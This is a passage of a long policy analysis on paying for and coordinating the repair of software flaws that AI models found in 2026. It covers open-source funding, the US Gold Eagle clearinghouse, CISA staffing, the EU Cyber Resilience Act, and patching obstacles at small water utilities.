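Checking a report takes two to eight hours of a maintainer's unbudgeted time, according to Christopher Robinson of OpenSSF in Axios' *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software* (2026). CNCF, the part of the Linux Foundation that looks after cloud software, gives a less precise estimate in *The AI-driven shift in vulnerability discovery* (2026) of hours to days, even for reports that turn out not to describe a vulnerability.

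The figures of two and ten days for the whole repair are assumptions, and the best available measurement doesn't give hours. For a talk at a conference of OWASP (2026), a software security non-profit, researchers used AI to analyse the code changes that fixed 1,127 flaws in 20 projects, including Firefox and PostgreSQL. They sorted the fixes into four classes of effort and found that a flaw's severity does not predict how much work it takes to fix. A funder therefore can't estimate the bill by counting the critical flaws. PHP's memory flaw, which occupied several people full time after two years of failed attempts, would have taken far more than ten days, and the four-line fix in Linux probably much less than two.

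The backlog estimates are too high to the extent that some of the 4,458 reports need no fix. They are too low because they leave out the work of copying each fix into old versions and the reports sent by organisations other than Anthropic. The price of a day's work also varies, from nothing for a volunteer to possibly well over 1,000 dollars for a specialist firm.

The 16.5 million dollars in cash would pay to clear the backlog almost twice over if each report took two days, but only a little over a third of it if each took ten. It would cover at most about one year of new reports. In practice it will cover less, because the foundations have promised much of it to other work. The companies involved could easily afford sums of this size. Anthropic's Glasswing credits alone have a face value more than twice the highest estimate for the backlog. The criticism that the joint efforts of 2026 supply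 no money for repair therefore goes too far, but the cash is small, and donors mostly give it once while reports arrive every month.

Some of this cost arises because Anthropic had sent 3,225 reports without an outside check. At two to eight hours each, checking them takes maintainers' time worth between 0.8 and 3.2 million dollars. Anthropic's 5.5 million dollars in cash gifts would cover that, but the money went to three large foundations and the Alpha-Omega fund, while the maintainers of hundreds of separate projects do the checking. A finder could instead pay each project a fixed fee for every unchecked report. The fee would compensate the people who do the work and give the finder a reason to check more reports before sending them.

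### Why the users of shared software underpay

The usual explanation for the shortage is that open-source software benefits many companies at once and has no price. For example, 1,000 companies might use a library with a flaw that will cost each of them $1,000 on average if nobody repairs it. The repair costs $100,000, a tenth of the $1 million they would lose together. But no company will spend $100,000 to save itself $1,000, and each does best if the others pay, since everyone may use the repaired library for free. If each paid $100, all of them would be $900 better off, but nobody can make them pay.

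A large user may have enough at stake to pay for the whole repair itself. A bank that expected to lose 300,000 dollars would do so, and everyone else would benefit if it published the result. The bank could also buy a private fix from a company that sells only to subscribers. Customers have a reason to pay for such a service because those who don't must wait or do without, which helps to explain why by far the largest sum of 2026 went into a subscription service.

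The staffing of critical projects fits this explanation fairly well. Tom's Hardware's *Nearly half of critical open-source software* summarises a report by The Data Drop on 23 critical projects, 11 of which have only one or two maintainers. Paul Eggert, a university teacher, is not paid for maintaining the time-zone file that Linux systems use. The developer of libjpeg-turbo, which handles images in Android and in every browser based on Chromium, gets occasional contracts worth three or four figures. Nick Wellnhofer, who maintained the widely used library libxml2 for years with little income, stepped down in September 2025.

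The list of 23 projects can't prove the general claim, because somebody chose them. A small team also doesn't always mean a neglected project. One careful person may be enough to maintain a file of time zones, until that person falls ill or retires. The list also includes SQLite, a database with about a trillion copies in use, where four people make a living from paid support. Curl has 11 people, a lead developer with a full-time salary and money from a German public agency, but its maintainers are still overloaded. The number of reports it receives grew much faster than any budget could have.

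Some companies pay open-source maintainers voluntarily. Sentry, which sells software for tracking errors, started the Open Source Pledge to recognise companies that do. By October 2026, the pledge's 37 members had paid 8.4 million dollars in two years, according to Sentry's *We just gave a million dollars to Open Source maintainers*. Sentry's own budgets for its last two years total 1.75 million dollars, so it probably contributed about a fifth of that sum. Sentry gave the PHP Foundation 45,000 dollars this year. The members are a tiny fraction of the companies that use open-source software, as the example of the 1,000 companies would lead one to expect.

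Quintin, of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital-rights group, concludes from the PHP emergency that corporations should contribute both money and people. Asking for people is sensible, because a company's engineers may already know the code. But each company can ignore him and keep using the software without contributing. Governments can avoid this problem by taxing everyone and paying to repair software that everyone uses.

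### Public money

Germany has gone furthest in this direction. In 2024 its Sovereign Tech Fund, now part of the Sovereign Tech Agency, committed 205,000 euros to PHP, according to Phoronix's *Sovereign Tech Fund Makes New Investments Into GNOME & PHP*. The agency says its PHP work includes a better system for distributing extensions, improved documentation and an automated test framework meant to reduce the burden on maintainers. It also paid for the 2024 audit that led a PHP developer to the memory flaw. The agency supports curl, OpenSSL, Log4j, FFmpeg and OpenSSH too, and is investing more than 1.2 million euros over 2026 and 2027 in KDE, which makes desktop software for Linux, according to OSS Funded's *KDE funding, AI vulnerability pressure, and foundation homes* (2026). Tarakiyee's *Join the Bug Resilience Program and get support for vulnerability management!* describes a further scheme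 that helps projects handle flaws.

These are modest amounts, and German taxpayers are paying for software that the whole world uses. Governments, like companies, can leave others to pay. A proposed European fund would spread the cost more widely. In October 2025 dozens of companies and civil-society groups asked the EU for at least 350 million euros over seven years, according to Open Future's *Public letter calls for EU investment in open source sustainability* (2025). That is 50 million euros a year, within the 15.6 to 78 million dollars estimated above for one year of Anthropic's reports, but the fund would also have to pay for all other maintenance.

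GitHub concedes in *We need a European Sovereign Tech Fund* that €350 million would not meet the need, but hopes it would attract money from industry and national governments. It wants them all to pay into one fund so that maintainers don't have to spend time looking for funders. The proposal is for the next long-term EU budget, which starts in 2028, so even if the EU accepts it in full, the money will come too late to help fix the flaws that AI models found in 2026.

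American public money has gone mainly to operators. In 2021 Congress set aside one billion dollars for the cyber defenses of state and local governments. The original schedule covered budget years 2022 to 2025 and has now ended. Maintainers have found federal money harder to get or to accept. In October 2025 the Python Software Foundation withdrew its application for a National Science Foundation grant (Willison, 2026, *Anthropic invests $1.5 million in the Python Software Foundation*). Three months later, Anthropic gave the Python Software Foundation 1.5 million dollars. Anthropic has an obvious interest in keeping Python secure because its models write and search Python code, but its gift covers only two years.

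Depending on a single public funder can leave a programme vulnerable. The US government funds the CVE catalogue, which gives each flaw its number, and in April 2025 that funding nearly ended at short notice before CISA extended the contract. In September 2025 CISA published a plan for the programme in which it called the catalogue a public good, promised continued government support and mentioned looking at varied sources of funding.

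In its statement on the episode, the Cybersecurity Tech Accord thanks the United States for paying and asks other governments to help fund and run the catalogue. It also wants CISA to publish milestones so that outsiders can check progress. Its reasoning about the risk of a single funder is sound, but its members' products and services depend on CVE numbers, and the statement contains no offer of money from them. Its proposal would make the catalogue safer by having taxpayers in other countries cover more of the cost.

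### Whether funded projects are more secure

DFRLab's *O$$ Security* (2024) tested whether funded software projects have better security than unfunded ones. DFRLab is part of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank. The study covered the 1,000 most popular packages in each of two large registries, one for Python and one for JavaScript. One tool detected whether a project had any of several kinds of funding, such as sponsorship through GitHub, and another, OpenSSF's Security Scorecard, rated its security practices from zero to ten.

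Three kinds of funding were associated with scores about one point higher or more among the Python packages, while only two kinds were associated with clearly better overall scores among the JavaScript packages. Projects with several funders tended to score higher than those with one or none. In both registries, funded projects were significantly more likely to have fixed their known vulnerabilities, which is the scorecard item most relevant to repair.

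The study can't show that the money caused this, because the data come from a single point in time and a well-run project with active maintainers is better placed to ask for money. DFRLab cites some evidence that funding comes before better scores. Tidelift, a company that paid maintainers to improve their scorecards, followed 26 projects for 20 months and saw their scores rise steadily, while those of other projects stayed level or fell. But Tidelift was assessing its own payments, and projects paid to raise their scores will naturally focus on the scores. The scorecard also rates practices, such as having a security policy, and nobody has shown how well these predict break-ins.

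DFRLab's answer to whether more money brings better security is "kind of". It also warns that if people define the problem as too little funding, they will count every grant as a success, whatever the project does with it. The 2026 announcements make this mistake easy, because most state a sum and none includes a commitment to fix a given number of flaws. Funders could at least publish how many known flaws their recipients had open before the grant and a year after it.

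### How quickly cash becomes skilled work

Critics of the case for more funding argue that the shortage is of people, and that money cannot produce an experienced maintainer within months. *An Overview of Cyber Security Funding for Open Source Software* (Ruohonen, Choudhary and Alami, 2024) also describes the underlying need as people, to maintain projects and sometimes to keep them going. A new engineer has to learn code that may be decades old, then earn enough trust for others to accept their changes.

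PHP's experience partly supports the critics. The Linux Foundation announced the 12.5 million dollars on 17 March 2026. On 18 May the PHP Foundation (2026) said that Alpha-Omega had given it a grant from this money for a new security team covering the wider range of PHP projects. The PHP Foundation's *One Month of Ecosystem Security Engineering* (2026), published on 23 June, reports that the team had set up its tools, begun to recruit volunteers, talked to 35 maintainers and shared hundreds of potential flaws with them. So three months after the announcement, the cash had produced mostly preparation and more potential flaws to check. Part of the grant also paid for scanning, which the donors' credits could have covered.

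DFRLab points out that many open-source projects have no formal leadership, so it is unclear who should receive a grant. Small grants spread over many projects also pay for little repair work. GitHub launched its Secure Open Source Fund with $1.25 million for 125 projects, or $10,000 each, tied to a three-week programme of security training. The training may teach maintainers to handle reports better, but at $1,000 a day the grant pays for only ten days of work.

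The critics are right about new maintainers, but cash can buy more time from existing ones much faster. Most of the PHP Foundation's 14 contractors work part-time, and someone who already knows the code can move from two days a week to four without training. Money can also keep people from leaving, as it might have kept Wellnhofer at libxml2. Some of the work needs less knowledge of a particular project, so Anthropic could probably get more findings checked by adding a seventh outside firm to the six it already uses.

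The length of a commitment matters at least as much as its size. Apache plans for at least three years, while the money for KDE and the Python Software Foundation covers two. OpenAI wants defenders to use up its billion dollars within six months, which is reasonable for access to models that will soon be out of date. Six months would be too short for paying maintainers, because few people will leave a steady job or reduce their hours for money that stops so soon.

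## What governments are asked to do and have done

Besides giving grants, a government can do four things for cyber defense. It can coordinate the people who find software flaws, fix them and install the fixes; tell them what attackers are doing; control who may use the strongest AI models; and set rules that software makers and operators must follow. The August signers asked governments for better coordination and faster access to models, but not for any new rule on software makers.

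| Role | What industry asks for | What governments have done |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Coordinator | Coordinated defense at every level of government | The US started Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for flaw reports, in July 2026 |
| Supplier of threat information | A CISA with its staff and partnerships restored, according to some security specialists | CISA still warns operators, with about a third fewer people than in January 2025 |
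| Gatekeeper of access to models | Faster trusted access and consistent rules on releases | The US ordered a scheme for early government review of new models and for a time restricted exports of Anthropic's |
| Rule-maker | Opinion is divided: a software trade group wanted fewer requirements, while some specialists want makers to be liable for flaws | The US sets repair deadlines for its own agencies; the EU sets duties for software makers |

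### Gold Eagle: who runs it and who takes part

President Trump's Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026 gave the Treasury 30 days to form an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse, in consultation with the National Cyber Director, the NSA and CISA. On 14 July, the White House (2026) announced the result, Gold Eagle, as a joint effort of the Treasury, CISA and the Defense Department (which the administration calls the Department of War). An executive order binds federal agencies, so companies can choose not to take part. National Law Review's *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* notes that participants have no duty to report anything and that the order rules out compulsory licensing of AI models.

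The administration set up Gold Eagle with the government's "existing authorities and resources", which means no new law and apparently no new money. Even so, one official told CNN that a team of industry and government engineers would "triage, prioritize and fix" flaws, as Hadas Gold (2026) reports in *White House launches AI cybersecurity clearinghouse*. The White House declined to name the companies involved and referred only to open-source partners and critical infrastructure companies. Anthropic has said it would take part, according to Cybersecurity Dive, and officials planned to search for flaws with its Mythos model, according to CyberScoop's *White House details ‘Gold Eagle’ clearinghouse for AI cyber threats*. As long as the other names are secret, maintainers can't tell which companies might see reports about their projects.

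The Treasury manages Gold Eagle, partly because large banks were among the first companies to use Mythos. Several specialists objected to this in Cybersecurity Dive's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026). Katie Moussouris, who heads the consultancy Luta Security and co-wrote the international standards on handling flaw reports, said the Treasury has no experience coordinating repairs and lacks the trust of researchers and maintainers. Alex Stamos of Corridor noted that Congress had already assigned CISA to spread awareness of flaws, and he wanted the government to restaff that agency instead.

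### What a clearinghouse can do, and what it can't

When someone reports a flaw through Gold Eagle, software checks whether the flaw looks real and whether somebody has already reported it. A report that passes opens a case in VINCE, an existing platform for coordinating disclosure, according to ExecutiveGov's *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting*. Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute runs VINCE, and analysts at its CERT Coordination Center can then work with the software's maker on a fix and a date for publishing the details.

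How much time a clearinghouse saves depends on how good the incoming reports are. Suppose three companies scan the same library and each reports 40 flaws, of which 25 are common to all three. The maintainer gets 120 reports about 70 different flaws. If all 70 are real, and each report takes two hours to check and each flaw ten hours to fix, the maintainer has 940 hours of work. Removing the 50 duplicates saves 100 hours, or about a tenth. If only 14 of the 70 are real, the total is 380 hours, and a clearinghouse that also screens out the false reports cuts that to 168. A clearinghouse therefore saves maintainers the most time when most reports are bad. Reports improved during 2026, and Chainguard's Dan Lorenc thinks the worry about validating them is already "a bit outdated".

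Even in the better case, the 140 hours of repair remain. Gold Eagle's engineers could draft a fix for a project they don't control, but its maintainers would still have to judge whether the fix breaks anything and then release it. SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) describes Gold Eagle as mainly a way to coordinate, not an instruction to companies to fix their flaws. In July the White House had advertised a system to "receive and patch" flaws at unprecedented speed. CISA's fact sheet of 14 August was more modest, describing software that takes in, validates and deduplicates reports to supplement the work of private organisations.

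Gold Eagle can also remove only the duplicates that reach it. In Luta Security's *Gold Eagle*, Moussouris writes that researchers around the world will keep scanning what they like and reporting directly to maintainers. The PHP case supports her, since Calif and OpenAI reported to PHP's own team and brought in the government later. Lorenc expects finders to turn to the clearinghouse when a flaw needs national coordination, but not as their first step. Moussouris considers coordinating the government's own scanning a more realistic goal.

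Moussouris argues that a central body can't rank repairs correctly for a hospital, a bank and a federal agency all at once, because each runs different systems and has different things to lose. She is right about the final order, but an operator with no analysts would still benefit from a rough one. The government also knows things that software makers don't, such as which industries a foreign intelligence service is trying to enter. Many of the specialists who doubted the rest of Gold Eagle thought it could help makers choose what to fix first and tell operators what to do if they can't patch.

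### What Gold Eagle has delivered

The White House said at the launch that Gold Eagle was already receiving and ranking flaws. A month later it was still closed to the public, according to *Gold Eagle Initiative*, by the law firm McDonald Hopkins. On 25 November the White House restated its purpose and added that it helps to widen companies' access to advanced AI models. *White House plans cyber overhaul, expands hiring*, a wire report of that release published by EdexLive, contains no figures for reports received, duplicates removed or flaws fixed.

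In the summer Moussouris had advised the government to measure repair times before it started, "or nobody will know if it helped". Without such figures, outsiders can't compare Gold Eagle with Anthropic's programme, whose dashboard at least shows how few reports have led to a patch. It is reasonable to withhold details of unfixed flaws, but publishing a monthly total wouldn't help attackers.

Staffing probably limits the results. Moussouris said the CERT Coordination Center can't afford enough analysts to run a programme of this size, and that reports could wait weeks or months. If that happens, a finder may get a slower answer through the clearinghouse than by writing to the maintainer.

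Companies also have a legal reason to hesitate. Gold Eagle relies on a 2015 law that protects companies from liability when they share information about cyber threats. When Gold Eagle launched, Congress had authorised those protections only until 30 September 2026, 11 weeks later. In GovCIO Media & Research's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring ‘Machine Speed’ to Cyber Defense*, Shane Barney, a former security chief at the US immigration service, said that persuading industry to take part could be one of the biggest difficulties.

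A collection of unfixed flaws is also valuable to attackers. Moussouris asks why anyone would hack a thousand organisations when they could hit one "bug jackpot". Cybernews' *Treasury, CIA, ODNI, FBI hacked* reports that hackers got into some systems of the Treasury's financial crimes bureau in November. The bureau's systems are not VINCE, which a university institute runs, so the break-in doesn't show that Gold Eagle's reports are at risk. But it won't have made companies more willing to report their flaws to a scheme that the Treasury manages.

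### CISA with a third fewer people

CISA, the US agency that warns most organisations about cyberattacks, lost about 1,000 people after January 2025, roughly a third of its workforce. According to IBTimes UK's *Trump Is Rebuilding US Cyber Defences After More Than 1,000 Staff Left*, about 600 of them took buyouts, and nearly all senior officials had left by mid-2025.

The administration has since changed direction, at least on hiring. CISA was sending out nearly 200 job offers in June 2026, according to Federal News Network's *CISA chief details hiring progress, AI BOD*. In September about 250 future employees were waiting for security clearance, according to *CISA has roughly 250 prospective hires awaiting clearance, agency chief says* (DiMolfetta, 2026). By late November the agency had added more than 200 people and expected over 400 more in the coming months, according to MeriTalk's *White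 House Details Cyber Policy Reorganization, CISA Hiring Push*. Senators were told at a hearing that month that CISA still had nearly 1,000 fewer employees than in January 2025. Even if all 400 arrive and nobody leaves, it will still be about 600 below its January 2025 level.

At the same time, the administration has proposed to shrink CISA again in the 2027 budget. MeriTalk's *Trump’s CISA Nominee Faces Senate Scrutiny Over Budget Cuts, AI Threats* gives the cut as 385 million dollars and about 867 positions. ProPublica's *This Cybersecurity Agency Is Supposed to Protect U.S. Elections* gives 700 million dollars and perhaps 900 layoffs. Either way, the proposed loss is larger than the hiring drive. Michael LoSapio, the nominee to lead CISA, told senators that he didn't necessarily believe "more money means more security" and would first look for gaps. The Homeland Security Secretary had already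 publicly identified one in June, saying that CISA probably needed around 600 more people and that hiring them could take a year.

The agency still does useful work. In July it identified a threat to American water systems and briefed state authorities and others about it. In August it joined the NSA and the FBI in warning about attacks on Siemens controllers. It also publishes a catalogue of flaws that attackers are known to use, which is probably its most efficient help to a small IT department. Hackaday reports that Microsoft had published more than 4,000 numbered flaws in 2026 by late October, and that only 26 of its flaws had entered the catalogue that year. An administrator who can't install every fix can start with those. But the catalogue lists a flaw only after attackers have used it, so it can't help the first victims.

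Some services have shrunk or ended. Several state election authorities told ProPublica that they had received no help from CISA during the main planning period for the 2026 midterm elections. Staff shortages were one reason, but the decision was also political, because Trump officials had accused the agency of censorship in its work on misinformation. According to The Vanguard USA's *CISA 2030 strategy drops all-hazards, orders service review* (2026), CISA published a strategy in October that concentrates on the infrastructure whose loss would do the most damage, and promised to begin reviewing its services within 60 days. The strategy doesn't identify which services will be reduced, so a small utility can't yet tell whether it should look for help elsewhere.

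Nobody has measured how the cuts have affected security. In August, Democratic members of Congress asked the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies, to investigate (Greig, 2026, *Lawmakers call for investigation into impact of CISA staffing cuts*). The administration's case for shrinking CISA is roughly that it could do its most important work just as well with fewer people. But private companies cannot easily replace the agency's work that depends on secret intelligence or on long-standing relationships with state water officials.

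### Joint warnings and guidance

Governments also issue advice together. The Five Eyes countries (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand), which share intelligence, published a joint warning to organisations in June 2026. A company that works in several of these countries therefore gets one message instead of a separate one from each. Like the August letter, though, such a warning is only a call to act.

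The guidance of 15 July on receiving flaw reports was more specific. CISA and the NSA wrote it with the British and Dutch cyber agencies and Japan's JPCERT/CC, according to Inside Privacy. Moussouris complains that it omits the international standard on investigating and fixing reported flaws. She co-wrote that standard, so she has a stake in it, but the omission matters because an organisation could follow advice on receiving reports perfectly and still leave every reported flaw unfixed. CISA's own access keys for Amazon's cloud were in a public code repository for six months, which Moussouris attributes to missing procedures for passing such problems to the right person.

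### The government as gatekeeper

Many in the AI industry want more consistent rules on releasing models, but the American government has intervened case by case. In June it temporarily restricted exports of Anthropic's models, and it also asked OpenAI to limit the release of a model.

Trump's June order was supposed to make this more regular. It told officials to set up a voluntary scheme by early August in which developers submit advanced models for government review up to 30 days before giving them to other trusted partners. The review lets the government look for dangers and start protecting its own systems while few people have the model. It can also delay access for everyone else. If attackers get a comparable model six months after defenders could have had it, a 30-day wait uses up a sixth of the defenders' head start. The review adds no delay if the developer would have spent those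 weeks on its own tests anyway.

The scheme is formally voluntary, but a developer that has seen the government cut off a competitor's exports may not feel free to refuse. A published rule with deadlines and a right of appeal would restrict developers more openly and let them plan for it.

### Rules for agencies and rules for software makers

The American government mostly makes binding security rules for itself. Federal agencies must now fix certain especially dangerous flaws within three days. But the government has withdrawn its requirement that suppliers sign a statement on how they develop software. The cyber strategy Trump published in March 2026 created no new regulatory duties for universities and colleges, according to EDUCAUSE, their technology association, in *Trump Administration Releases Cyber Strategy*.

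The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in 2024, places legal duties on the makers of most hardware and software sold in the EU, wherever they are based. The first large duty began in September 2026, as Help Net Security's *Week in review* (2026) notes. A maker that learns that attackers are using a flaw in its product must warn the authorities within 24 hours and send a fuller report within 72 hours. A final report is due within 14 days of a fix becoming available. Under the Act as adopted, most other duties start on 11 December 2027, including a duty to provide security updates for as long as people can expect to use the product, normally at least five years.

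Britain has a narrower law, which since April 2024 has barred makers of internet-connected consumer devices from shipping them all with the same default password and required them to publish a contact for reporting flaws. American companies that signed CISA's Secure by Design pledge promised to work on both. The British law also requires makers to tell customers how long they will provide security updates, but it sets no minimum.

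The European reporting duty covers the five questions better than any of the voluntary texts. It specifies who must act, what they must report and by when. National authorities check compliance and can fine a company up to 15 million euros or 2.5 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The maker pays the full cost of complying, so the Act provides no more resources than a pledge does.

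### What a duty changes

The biggest difference between a law and a voluntary commitment is that a law also applies to companies that would never sign a pledge. A maker of cheap routers with no interest in security has to follow the EU's rules to sell there. A legal duty also helps a company's security staff, who can cite a deadline and a possible fine when they ask for money.

The American requirement for signed statements had nobody to enforce it. The European reporting duty has a weak point too, because the 24 hours start only when the company becomes aware of an attack. Aurimas Bakas, who heads Copla, advises makers to define in advance what counts as becoming aware and to keep a register of every product version still in use. A company that does neither may learn of an attack late, and so report it late, without breaking the deadline.

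The reporting duty also does little for flaws that only researchers know about, because it begins only when a flaw is attacked. In the PHP case, 67 days passed between Calif's report and the earliest known attempt to use the flaw, and a duty to report attacks would not have sped up the repair during that time. The longer support period that makers must offer from December 2027 addresses repair more directly. It should reduce the number of products abandoned while customers still use them, a problem the August signers left to buyers.

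The rules for makers also don't ensure that customers install patches, so they could remain exposed for months even if a maker met every deadline in the Act. In a survey by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, 45 per cent of companies that manage IT services for others took more than three months to apply critical patches to critical systems.

Supporters of pledges can fairly object that reporting takes people away from repair, since the engineers who understand an attack are often the ones who have to write the fix, and the first report is due while they are still working out what happened. Reports of unfixed flaws also accumulate at the authorities, creating a smaller version of the target for attackers that Moussouris fears from Gold Eagle. But a first warning can be short, and other users of the product may need it to protect themselves.

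### The burden on small projects

A volunteer who publishes free code without selling it has no duties under the Cyber Resilience Act. Foundations that support open-source software for commercial use have light duties, such as having a security policy and cooperating with the authorities, and they don't face fines. Small companies that sell software have heavier duties. Even a firm of three people has to notice attacks on weekends and report them within 24 hours, so in practice somebody is always on call. The Act does exempt small companies from fines for missing the 24-hour deadline.

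The Act may affect maintainers indirectly. A company responsible for the open-source parts in its product has a reason to ask their maintainers how they test code and how long they'll support it. Volunteers can ignore these questions, but reading them still takes time.

The Act could give maintainers some help, because from December 2027 a maker that finds a flaw in an open-source component must tell the component's maintainers and share the code for any fix it has written. Akrites' members have promised something similar, but the law will also apply to companies that have joined no programme. The maintainers of a widely used library might then get the same finding from dozens of companies, only some with a patch. A clearinghouse could sort those reports for them if the companies sent their findings there before contacting the project.

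## Installing fixes in hospitals, water utilities and local governments

Software fixes don't help a water utility that has nobody to install them. In July 2026 alone, attackers targeted more than 100 internet-accessible water systems in at least 12 US states, according to SecureWorld's *Over 100 U.S. Water Utilities Targeted in July Alone, CISA Confirms* (2026). They mostly went after programmable logic controllers, the small industrial computers that control pumps and valves.

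CISA said that none of these attacks had caused significant disruption, but WaterISAC's *CISA Issues Alert Urging Water and Wastewater Utilities to Protect OT* (2026) mentions boil-water notices and utilities that had to run their equipment by hand for long periods. Officials suspected Iranian involvement but had not confirmed it by early August.

### Why a released fix may never arrive

Some equipment cannot be patched, because controllers can stay in service long after their maker has stopped issuing updates. The FBI (2026) warned utilities on 30 July that attackers routinely look for such devices. The operator then needs a new device, which costs far more than a patch. Hinchman (2026) told Congress in *Critical Infrastructure Protection*, testimony for the Government Accountability Office, that many water systems predate today's threats and that poorer utilities may not be able to afford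 upgrades. Security spending also competes with spending to meet the legal requirement to deliver clean water.

Pump controllers and hospital patient record systems have to be available day and night, so operators can't easily stop them to install an update. A faulty update could leave a town without water, so a careful operator tests it on a spare device first, then waits for a quiet period to install it. A utility that owns only one controller of a given type has no spare to test on.

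Suppliers often control the equipment. Cybersecurity Dive reports that IT consultants frequently install devices at water utilities and leave without documenting what they did. As a result, the utility may not know which updates apply. Hospitals usually need the manufacturer of a scanner or infusion pump to approve any change to its software. In such cases, the operator may only be able to request a fix and wait for it.

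The most common obstacle is probably that nobody on staff is responsible for installing fixes. In a 2025 survey by the American Water Works Association, a trade body, 26 per cent of small water systems reported little or no ability to put security measures in place, according to Water Finance & Management's *AWWA State of the Industry report says capital funding is top sector*. The real share may be higher, because utilities with no time for security are probably less likely to answer surveys. In small towns, the same few people often run both the water utility and the local government. Chelsie Johnson, who runs public works in Wilder, Idaho, a town of about 1,500, told Cybersecurity Dive that her focus was on "keeping the water running through town and the toilets flushing".

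American law requires larger water systems to assess their risks and write emergency plans. According to the Congressional Research Service (2026), more than 70 per cent of the systems that the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) inspected between September 2023 and a notice it issued in 2024 violated basic parts of that requirement. The EPA has told auditors that wastewater plants and certain drinking water systems face no such requirement, and that it has little power to close this gap.

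### What an operator can do instead of patching

Operators of Siemens controllers can do much to protect them without a patch. *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (NSA, 2026), an advisory that American agencies issued in August 2026, groups its preventive advice into seven steps, only one of which is installing updates. It advises operators to first list every controller, its software version and any route from outside that leads to it. Most of the other steps are compensating controls, which reduce risk without fixing the underlying flaw.

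The most important step is to disconnect the controller from the internet, so that an attacker in another country can't reach it to exploit a flaw. The agencies also want a barrier between the industrial network and the office network, so that a billing clerk who opens a malicious email doesn't give the attacker a path to the pumps. Where managers need readings from the plant, a one-way gateway can send data out without letting commands in.

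The next layer limits what an intruder can do. Passwords and write protection on the controller stop a stranger from changing its program, and multi-factor authentication protects any remote login that has to remain. Monitoring may help staff notice an intruder, for example when someone connects when no work is scheduled.

These measures have drawbacks too. Utilities use remote access because water systems cover large areas, and without it they may have to send someone to a pump house at night to check a tank. Isolation also fails if one forgotten modem stays connected, and in July attackers most often came in through controllers wired directly to a cellular modem. *CISA Warns Water Utilities* (Paganini, 2026) describes CISA's follow-up guidance of 21 August on how utilities can find their own exposed devices. The FBI treats compensating controls for abandoned equipment as temporary and advises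 setting a firm date for retiring each device.

Taking a controller off the internet, as the August advisory recommends, is a single change that one person at a small utility or a contractor can make. The advisory also recommends a separate environment for testing updates and specialised software for detecting intruders. These are harder for small utilities because they require a budget and staff that a town like Wilder doesn't have. The advisory partly allows for this by telling utilities that rely on contractors to give them the document and ask them to carry it out.

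### A free model for a town with two water workers

Suppose an AI developer gives a town of 1,500 people free use of a capable model. One of the town's two water workers can spare two hours a week for security. The workers ask the model to help secure the water system, and it lists 60 possible weaknesses based on photographs, invoices and old drawings. The hours in the table are invented, but the steps follow the August advisory.

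| Step | What the model can do | What people must do, and who | Hours |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| List the equipment | Turn notes and photographs into an inventory | A worker visits each pump house, opens the cabinets and looks for devices nobody recorded | 24 |
| Judge the output | Explain and rank the 60 weaknesses | A worker decides, for half an hour each, which are real and which matter | 30 |
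| Arrange downtime | Draft a schedule and a letter to the supplier | A worker gets the supplier's agreement and picks a night | 6 |
| Test the update | Write a checklist | The supplier tries the update on a spare controller, with a worker present | 8 |
| Install it, and undo it if necessary | Write instructions | A worker and the supplier save the old program, install the update and stand by | 12 |

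The total is 80 hours, or 40 weeks at two hours a week. If the workers trust the model's ranking and examine only the top ten weaknesses, judging takes five hours instead of 30. The total falls to 55 hours, which still takes more than six months at that pace. OpenAI wants defenders to use up its billion dollars of subsidised access in about six months.

The pump has to be stopped for long enough to undo the update if it fails. Suppose the town uses 10,000 litres an hour at night and can spare 60,000 litres from its tank, so the pump can stop for six hours. Installing the update takes an hour and checking it takes another. If it fails, restoring the old program and restarting the pump takes three more, for a total of five hours. With only 40,000 litres to spare, the town could install the update but couldn't safely undo it, and the workers would have to be ready to run the pump by hand.

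Judging the model's output is harder than it appears from the table. The model may recommend closing a remote connection without knowing that a worker uses it every night to check the tank. It may rank a flaw in the billing computer above one in the only pump that serves the school. Anthropic's model rated far more open-source flaws as serious than the maintainers did, and water workers have less experience than maintainers at spotting wrong ratings. Letting the model probe live controllers would give it better information, but old devices may stop working when scanned.

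### Staff before software

After the August letter, security advisers made much the same point in *AI Defense Open Letter Highlights Critical Infrastructure Readiness Gap* (2026) from IANS, which advises corporate security teams. Summer Craze Fowler said that access to frontier models won't help organisations without staff who know what to do with it. Such a model can answer the same question differently on different days, so somebody has to build fixed limits around it, such as a rule that it may recommend a change to a pump but never make one. She asked who would build those limits "at a local water company".

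Her criticism is convincing for the smallest operators, but less so for a regional hospital group with a few IT staff, who may know what to do and lack only the time. IANS itself recommends using AI where staffing gaps are greatest, and thinks a tool for ranking flaws could do the sorting that an understaffed team never gets to. In the invented town, that kind of sorting saved 25 of 80 hours, though workers still had to open the cabinets and stand by the pump. Imperfect sorting by a model can still be better than none, as long as the operator treats the list as a starting point.

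Wolfgang Goerlich objected that no hospital or water utility had signed the August letter. Their signatures alone would have made little difference, but their advice might have changed what companies offer. DEF CON Franklin, a volunteer scheme, studied the free services that security companies had offered to water utilities and found that most were useless to them. Some required the utility to buy an expensive device before it could use the free licence. Others produced data that only a paid consultant could interpret. Free use of an AI model has the same drawback if the utility has to hire someone to direct it.

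Josh More objects that retiring old systems, separating networks and limiting users' privileges do more good than learning another security technology. The agencies' most urgent advice about the July attacks supports his view, because taking controllers off the internet requires no AI. He gives no data, though, and his alternatives also need staff. Those staff must know what is on a network before separating it, and a model that helps map it could speed that up. His argument also applies better to the AI companies' access schemes than to the August letter, whose advice to ordinary organisations included much of what he recommends.

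### Volunteers, coaches and paid monitoring for water utilities

DEF CON Franklin began in late 2024 as a project of the DEF CON hacker conference, the University of Chicago and the National Rural Water Association. By August 2026 it had sent 27 volunteers to 21 utilities in seven states. They help staff change default passwords, map their networks and write down what to do in an attack, which almost none of the utilities had done. A lack of volunteers did not limit the project. When Braun first asked for volunteers, 350 people signed up before he shut down the website, according to The Record's *DEF CON volunteers step up to help water sector*.

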